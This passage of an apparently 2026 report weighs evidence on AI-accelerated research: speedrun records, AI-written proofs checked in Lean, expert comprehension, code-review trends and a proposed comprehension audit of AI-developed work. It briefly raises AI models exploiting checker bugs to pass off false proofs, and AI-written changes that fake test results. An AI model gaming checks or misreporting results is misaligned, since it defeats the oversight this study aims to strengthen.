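| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of similar problems | Busiest in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, with no acceleration |
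| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on how fast the work grows for larger matrices | Almost flat since 1990 |

METR found this puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model and very little computing power to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. If AI makes such gains so easy, they should appear in the public records.

One of the seven series, for matrix multiplication, has since changed completely. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n^ω operations, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower the exponent ω (omega). Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 reduced it by a total of 0.0024. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, among the results in OpenAI's October release. The previous best was 2.371177, according to Big O Speedrun,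 a website that tracks such limits, so one paper lowered the exponent by about 50 times as much as those six improvements combined. Within a week, other people had built on the release to lower the exponent for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, from 1.9992 to 1.962.

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, but a lower ω may not speed it up. ω describes how the work grows as matrices become infinitely large, and a method with a better exponent can be slower at every size anyone uses. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas. The matrix multiplication series is a record of theorems, so its jump is further evidence of acceleration in mathematics and does not contradict METR's finding about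 working software.

Some discoveries have practical uses, but they speed up model training as a whole by much less than they speed up the routine they improve. METR cites a 2025 example in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public series closest to AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a set level of accuracy in predicting text. Some of the entrants' methods have spread beyond the contest. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training that first appeared in the speedrun.

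In April 2026, METR (2026) published *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a classification of all 77 records set since May 2024. Together, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used Claude Code to help sort the records by the depth of the idea and by its origin. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, produced a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for deep ideas and breakthroughs. Methods that entrants imported unchanged from elsewhere contributed 6.7-fold, adapted methods 3-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. (These factors multiply.)

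Much of the early speed therefore came from catching up with research that already existed. Consistent with this, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the contest's gains amount to about 1.6-fold a year when spread over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, the model the contest imitates. Anyone who treated the speedrun's rate of improvement as the pace of research would greatly overestimate that pace.

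Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, always alongside a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but most recent human records were no deeper, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent, Station, discovered that the training program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had noticed. This suggests that the skill behind the surge in security findings can also be useful in AI research.

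The record also doesn't show failed attempts, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. The agents may have learned relevant ideas from their training data, and some tricks that help a tiny model do nothing for a large one. Training is also only one part of building an AI system. By August, five records were credited to AI, and METR thought undisclosed AI use might explain some of the faster progress since September 2025.

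Human effort on the contest has been modest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. The total speed-up by then was 33-fold, which implies about 5,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for three full-time researchers.

AI agents can now make thousands of attempts at a record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that worked for two weeks in a separate track, where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. They made about 10,000 training runs, and the best lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of 2%. The runs took about 14,000 hours of chip time, which is more than most human entrants would be willing to use.

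Newer models do better, though part of the improvement also comes from more effort. Prime Intellect later compared models by how much of the gap they could close between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record, which was 2,600 steps by then.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
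| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is much smaller after 24 hours than in the final results, but both did more than twice as well as Opus 4.8 in that time. A series like this could show AI getting better at AI research, because each model gets the same task and the same amount of time. It would need to cover many more generations of models. The human record, perhaps set with AI help, was still ahead of the models.

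### From discoveries to better AI

METR suggests that mathematics and working algorithms may differ because people spend more on AI in some fields, because some problems suit AI better, or because the data are too poor to reveal a change. AI can check proofs and software flaws more easily than ideas for training models. If it is strong mainly where checking is easy, it will look most impressive in the fields where discoveries are also easiest to count.

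On this view, the surge of discoveries in mathematics could reflect rapid progress on only one type of problem. The speedrun provides only early signs that the skill that produced the proofs also applies to designing and testing AI systems.

The remaining explanation is secrecy, which would instead make public counts understate progress. A company has good reason to publish a notable proof but keep a better training method secret. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently, but METR considers it quite plausible that companies are finding such improvements at an increasing rate without disclosing them. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help outside users develop frontier language models. Results in public contests could therefore fall further behind what companies' systems can do internally, and a flat count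 of public discoveries would be weak evidence that progress was not accelerating.

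## Can experts follow what AI systems discover and design?

People often propose AI results that experts can check or use but cannot understand as another warning sign. The most famous example is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which computers have verified but no person has read in full. But engineers have used designs they could not explain for decades, and mathematicians have relied on proofs too long to check by hand since 1976, without an intelligence explosion following.

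Experts can fail to follow a result for four reasons. The ideas may be too difficult for them. The argument may be too long for anyone to read, even if each step is easy. There may be so many results that nobody reads most of them carefully. Or the result may come from a search that tries huge numbers of candidates and keeps the best, so that no explanation exists. Difficulty is the most worrying reason, because it would mean that AI systems were producing ideas that the people responsible for them could not understand.

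### What Lean verified

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge's file had 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean by hand. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper came with the file.

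Checking the proof took about a day. Independent mathematicians ran the file through several checkers, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

A Lean proof can still mislead if the statement in the code differs from the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would reject any supposed proof of this statement, but it cannot detect that the statement differs from the intended theorem.

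This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a particular function equals zero, because Mathlib already contained a definition of that function. Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. By far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

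The same post also found that roughly 290 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but anyone who counts papers with Lean code will overstate how many main results Lean has checked.

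The kernel could also have a bug. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no AI system try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker with a proof that its method never accepts a false theorem, and mathematicians used it on Alpöge's file. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under heavy supervision. The proof does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns the checker into a working program, so running several checkers is still worthwhile.

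### Length

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The checkers resolved the doubt about correctness within a day, but the objection about understanding and responsibility still stands. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), described "rigorous human understanding" of the proof as still to come. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

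The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true whether or not the file counts as one. But it points to what mathematicians still lack, which is an explanation they could reuse on the next problem.

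In his announcement of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a simpler counterpart. Stepanov's method depends on how many times over a function equals zero at the same point, an idea with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another. For prime numbers up to X, the chain has √X links. Alpöge chose the general direction, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he still has to work at understanding the argument. On 1 December, 11 days after the release, the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

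Much of the remaining difficulty is the proof's length. Landymore reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, which would take one person more than 11 years to read at 20 pages every working day. Alpöge bets that most of the argument is unnecessary. Two weeks is also a short time to absorb any major proof. Williams reported in late November that mathematicians were also still working through a rival draft proof of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

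Proofs often get shorter over time. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete 500-page proof that fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the quadratic formula. Mathematicians mostly ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

Other proofs have stayed long. The classification of finite simple groups takes up well over 10,000 journal pages, by many authors. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Fifty years later, nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand. Thomas Hales used a computer in 1998 to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and the referees gave up after several years, saying they were 99% certain that the proof was correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem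 Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture among the results that computers have since checked completely. The Riemann proof is far longer than these earlier proofs, but mathematicians have dealt with proofs of this kind for half a century.

Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that a theorem might even have no proof shorter than 10 billion lines, nearly 600 times the length of Alpöge's file. No amount of talent or good writing would make such a proof readable. But the difficulty would come from the theorem, so it would be little evidence of how advanced the AI was.

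### Difficulty

VP ≠ VNP is a better candidate for a result that needed an idea people did not have. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

The theorem is about two ways of calculating a single number from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the two differ only in some plus and minus signs. Those signs greatly affect how hard the calculation is, as Aaronson explains in *Avi Wigderson's "Permanent" Impact on Me*. A computer can find determinants quickly, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is at least as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems. VP ≠ VNP means that no method based on addition and multiplication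 can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size.

Before AI, people had proved only much weaker results. One approach is to ask how large a determinant must be to reproduce the permanent of a grid with n rows. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives the best lower bound known at the time, which was n²/2 rows. The new theorem implies that no fixed power of n is enough, and an improvement that large suggests a new idea, not just a longer calculation. In a post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

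An idea that was hard to find may still be easy enough to learn. The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system of simple equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

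OpenAI released the proof on 6 October. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the release's proofs had yet been understood by anyone. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness". She then spent nearly all her time on it, working with the model GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By 30 October she had given two whiteboard talks on the proof and could identify its main innovation, a new kind of code, and two ingredients that might be useful elsewhere.

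In under four weeks, the "alien" construction had become something a specialist could teach, so bad writing probably caused much of the initial difficulty. But this was a favourable case, because the problem was famous and several of the world's leading experts worked on it together. It might take years for anyone to put the same effort into an equally strange proof of a less famous result.

In physics, experts have misjudged AI work that they were able to follow. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, until physicists found mistakes in the human solutions. People could still understand the work well enough to see their own errors once they looked, but an expert's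 rejection of an AI's answer is now weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Evaluators could track how often experts reject an answer and later accept it, which would show when the AI was becoming more reliable than its graders.

A result can also surprise experts without teaching them much. A physicist wrote on Planet Musings that Anthropic's models had completed a "nine-loop" calculation in quantum field theory, a very detailed correction to a simpler prediction. Experts had not expected this, but the physicist knew of no fundamental insight gained from it.

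### Volume

Experts can fall behind even when results are clear, if there are enough of them. If one expert spent three weeks on each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release, the whole release would take about 45 years of work. In late November Aaronson described an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs, in which a computer questions a powerful but untrusted quantum machine. The paper would have been a top result of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it within days.

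Authors can reduce the backlog by explaining results before they publish them. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it uses no randomness, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

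That paper's ideas came from AI at least as much as those in the Riemann proof did, but readers got a version that three experts had already worked through. So how incomprehensible AI's discoveries seem depends partly on how people release them. Aaronson contrasts how two companies released their results. OpenAI published its proofs as they were and left mathematicians to race to explain them. For two other results, Anthropic paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up its model's main idea for solving 3SUM and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network faster. If more companies did this, the apparent gap between AI's discoveries and experts' understanding would shrink, even if AI's ideas were becoming more advanced.

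STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to require evidence that authors understand their papers. For the 2027 edition, an author must explain each paper in a video. The conference also limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

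The videos could give researchers a large, standardised sample of experts explaining recent work. But authors can rehearse with an AI model and skip the parts they do not understand, so live questions would be a better test. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by theory faculty for a similar test in hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

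Others want to reward explanation more. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Quanta Magazine reported in October that Caltech students had planned a contest to solve open problems with AI but changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. Their targets included a proof of more than 250 pages that had filled a journal issue in 1963.

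Translating everything into Lean would not clear the backlog, because that would mainly verify proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large project of this kind but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### Designs that come without an explanation

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes how a program produced the shape. The program generated random wire shapes, simulated how well each would send and receive signals, then repeatedly combined and altered the best ones. In tests, a pair of the evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones.

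The engineers understood the physics and could calculate how the antenna would perform, but they could not give a reason for each bend, as someone who had designed it by hand could have. This hardly mattered for this mission, because they could measure the antenna before launch. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the team changed the requirements and ran the search again, which took about a month. They did not need to work out which bend to alter.

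More recently, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University used AI to design radio chips. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design…* (2024), they trained a neural network to predict how patterns of metal on a chip would affect high-frequency signals. A search could then use those predictions to find a pattern that should deliver the performance an engineer wanted. The resulting patterns look almost random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the project's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, said when Princeton announced the work. He also warned that the AI still produced some faulty designs that human engineers had to correct. As with the antenna, engineers can test whether a chip works by building and measuring it, even if they don't know why it works.

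Good test results are less reassuring when conditions change. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a similar search to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. A few of the circuit's components had no wired connection to its output, yet it worked less well without them. The circuit depended on physical quirks of that particular chip and was reliable only near the temperatures at which it had evolved. Tests on the same chip at those temperatures would not have revealed these weaknesses, but an engineer who understood the design might have predicted them. Similarly, a training method that nobody can explain could work in small experiments but fail when a company uses it to train a much larger model.

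People can sometimes recover an explanation that the search did not provide. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for patterns that guided its play but were rare in human games. They kept only the patterns that another AI system could learn from examples, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others and then tried new ones based on the same patterns. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

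The result shows that even the best human players had more to learn from AlphaZero and could learn some of it quickly. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers had filtered out whatever the other AI system could not learn. The study therefore does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

### Measuring comprehension

The simplest way to track comprehension over time is to measure how long after a result's release the first independent human explanation appears. The autumn's results give a few starting points.

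| Result | Release | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest routes | 5 October | Already in the paper |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | Talks by Moshkovitz about three weeks later |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Outline from Alpöge on the same day, but no full understanding by 4 December |
| Minimum spanning trees | 23 November | Already in the paper |

An indicator of how long people take to explain AI systems' results has to compare results of the same age. A proof released last week can't yet have taken a year to explain, so an average over only the explained results will make recent delays look too short. A better measure would be the share of each month's results that people had explained after 30, 90 and 365 days. The share that people ever explain matters more in the long run, but it takes years to measure.

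Both figures depend heavily on how much attention experts give each result. Experts rush to explain famous theorems and ignore obscure ones, so the share explained could fall just because AI was solving more obscure problems. To avoid this, a research funder could pick 50 results at random every quarter and pay specialists to spend a fixed time on each. If they explained 60%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the sample could reveal a large change but not a small one.

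The funder would also need a way to test whether specialists understand the proofs they explain. Other experts could ask which assumptions a proof needs, where it would fail if applied to a similar but false statement, and how to adapt it to a new case. To answer, a specialist has to know what each part of the argument is for, which a summary may not reveal. Specialists could study with AI, since Moshkovitz's work with GPT-6 Astra suggests that it can help people learn a proof, but they should take the test without it so that they can't just read out a model's answers.

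Scores on such a test could also help to separate the four causes, if experts sat it under different conditions.

| Cause | What the test would show |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Scores stay low even after experts study a short, well-written account for a long time |
| Length | Scores are low for the full argument but high for a shortened version |
| Volume | Experts do well on the results they have time to study, but most results have no readers |
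| Search without explanation | Experts can confirm that a design works but cannot predict what would happen if someone changed it |

Human-written results of similar age and length should go through the same test. Otherwise the funder might mistake the normal difficulty of advanced mathematics for something new about AI. The most alarming pattern would be a steady fall in scores on short, clear accounts of AI's ideas, with no similar fall for human work.

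### Why incomprehension and an explosion can occur separately

Experts could not fully follow the evolved antenna's design or the proof of the four-colour theorem, though neither came from an intelligence explosion. Today's AI could produce many more such cases. If a company ran an unchanged model on ten times as many open problems, it would overwhelm mathematicians with results without making AI any better at improving AI.

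The argument that the Riemann proof is a warning sign is about capability. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it the result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof came sooner than forecasters expected. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Anyone who shared those expectations should now expect faster progress in mathematics. Whether the same abilities will speed up AI research remains open. People's failure to understand the proof does little to settle that question, because a six-page proof found by the same model would have been just as strong a sign of what AI can do.

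An explosion could also happen while experts understood every step. AI research can advance through small improvements, such as better settings, cleaner data and faster code, and anyone in the field can follow most of these. Three hundred changes that each made training 1% more efficient would together make it about 20 times as efficient. If AI found the next three hundred in half the time, and the three hundred after that in half the time again, progress would be accelerating rapidly even if experts could understand every change. Better AI might also write better explanations, so comprehension scores could rise during an explosion.

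The measure of comprehension most relevant to an intelligence explosion would be how well experts understand the methods that AI companies use to build their next models. Outside mathematicians cannot measure this because many of those methods are secret. The experts tested would have to be the companies' own staff, some of whom no longer read all the code that AI writes for them.

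## Do AI researchers still understand their own AI-written work?

Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they no longer follow all the work AI does for them. When researchers insist on understanding every change, their company can move only as fast as they can read. Dropping that requirement removes the limit, so researchers' understanding could decline before AI progress speeds up.

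### Volume before difficulty

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI may produce more work than humans can oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. Changes that researchers have no time to read may contain faked test results, half-finished features or misunderstandings of what the researchers wanted. Such flaws can end up in a trained model. If the company notices them, it may have to retrain the model to remove them.

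The best-known employee statement comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An anonymous employee describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another employee had not written any code for about five months.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

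These remarks come from a few people who chose to speak, so they cannot show how common the experience is. A researcher can also read less code and still understand how the system works. Roon's remark is the most useful indicator because it describes a change over a stated period.

Company practice seems to be moving the same way. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, published a list of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, automated reviewers check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, which may number in the thousands. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the result.

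Existing company statistics don't measure whether researchers understand their AI-written work. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, but that could mean Claude makes fewer mistakes or people notice fewer of them. When Anthropic counts AI as leading a piece of work, a person still has to supervise the work and approve the output, but can do so without understanding it.

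### Code review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence in 2,135 public collections of code on the website GitHub, from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review and comment on line by line before merging it into the shared code. By the end, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI tools. This is a minimum for AI use, because many tools leave no trace.

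The study separates out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. It calls them fleet operators and assumes they use automation to submit changes, but it does not check whether AI wrote the code.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
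| Other accounts, AI detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

The comment rates count only human comments on changes that a person had reviewed. They fell by more than half for ordinary accounts, mostly because changes got larger. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI also received about 1.1 comments each, but averaged about 770 lines. People wrote about twice as many comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, on almost five times as much code. These figures fit the argument about volume better than the idea that reviewers stopped trying.

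The decline for fleet operators is less clear. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026, so much of the overall fall to 20% came from projects that joined the sample later. Only 3% to 7% of fleet operators' changes received any line-by-line human comments in the nine months to June 2026, so a few heavily discussed changes can move their comment rate.

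Comments are also only a rough measure of understanding, because a reviewer may understand a change perfectly and have nothing to add. AI reviewers may catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent. The line counts include files that programs generate automatically, which nobody would normally read. The comment rate also fell almost as much for changes without detected AI. Undetected AI use could explain this, but so could other shifts in how projects work.

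Staff at leading AI companies may behave differently from open-source programmers. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a falling comment rate as a reason to examine the work more closely. They add that a stable rate would not prove that people understood the code.

### Using AI and learning less

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on whether using AI causes people to understand less. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

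The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers learned by fixing their own mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI.

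They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
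| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the differences may partly reflect ability or interest. Still, the two people with the best scores let AI write the code and then questioned it. This suggests that people can delegate work to AI and still understand it if they take the time.

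The experiment lasted about an hour and tested whether people learned something new, not whether experts lost what they already knew. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Those without AI did better at every level of experience. The result matters to AI companies because their systems change constantly, so even senior staff must keep learning. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be greater with today's agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant.

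Nobody knows how large the effect is across a whole company. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn.

### When oversight becomes empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum level of understanding people need for human oversight to work. Oversight below this threshold is "empty oversight", meaning that people still approve AI's work but could not control it if something went wrong.

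To stay above the threshold, people must be able to find errors in plausible-looking work, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another.

A programmer must know what assumptions a system depends on, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way, but doesn't have to remember the exact syntax of a language. An employer could test this by planting a bug and asking the programmer to diagnose it without AI. If programmers can respond to a failure only by handing it back to AI, they probably no longer understand the system well enough.

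Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly. While AI works well, it makes up for whatever people no longer understand, so tests pass and output looks normal. The lost understanding shows only when something unusual happens and people have to work out what went wrong. More reliable AI could make the problem worse, because people would get less practice at handling failures. If this is right, ordinary performance figures will give little warning, and the defect counts that Chan and colleagues propose would rise only after the damage was done.

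The threshold is theoretical, and Lin and colleagues have not measured where it lies or shown that the decline is sudden. Willison quotes an anecdote from Margaret-Anne Storey that fits their account. She coached a team of students on a software project, and by the seventh or eighth week they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. An AI company might recover more easily, because it has far more expertise and AI that can explain code to its staff.

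### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing researchers' understanding directly with a comprehension audit, an oral examination similar to a thesis defence. The people responsible for a piece of AI development must explain it without AI help. The audit is still a proposal, and its grading rules have never been tested in practice.

Ideally, the auditors are outside experts who work inside the company for months. They learn how its systems work, follow its experiments and code changes, and choose a contribution to examine, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of separate code changes. Auditors choose some at random and others because they look important or seem, from the records, to have received little attention from people.

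The auditors prepare their questions before telling the team. They hold the meeting soon enough that the team cannot learn the work from scratch. Participants may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after they approved the work.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. No one has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. How much they need to know depends on the subject.

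| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

Under the last row, the team needs to understand only as much about a model's inner workings as is normal in the field. This allows for the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models.

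Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case, which they wrote with the help of Claude Fable. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. All the routine checks look healthy. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version could therefore win on tests it never finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

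In a second invented case, an engineer discards a strange result for a poor reason but understands the analysis and recognises the flaw when questioned. That team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand their work rather than how well they did it.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a less important gap by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap. If the team does not hold the meeting in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

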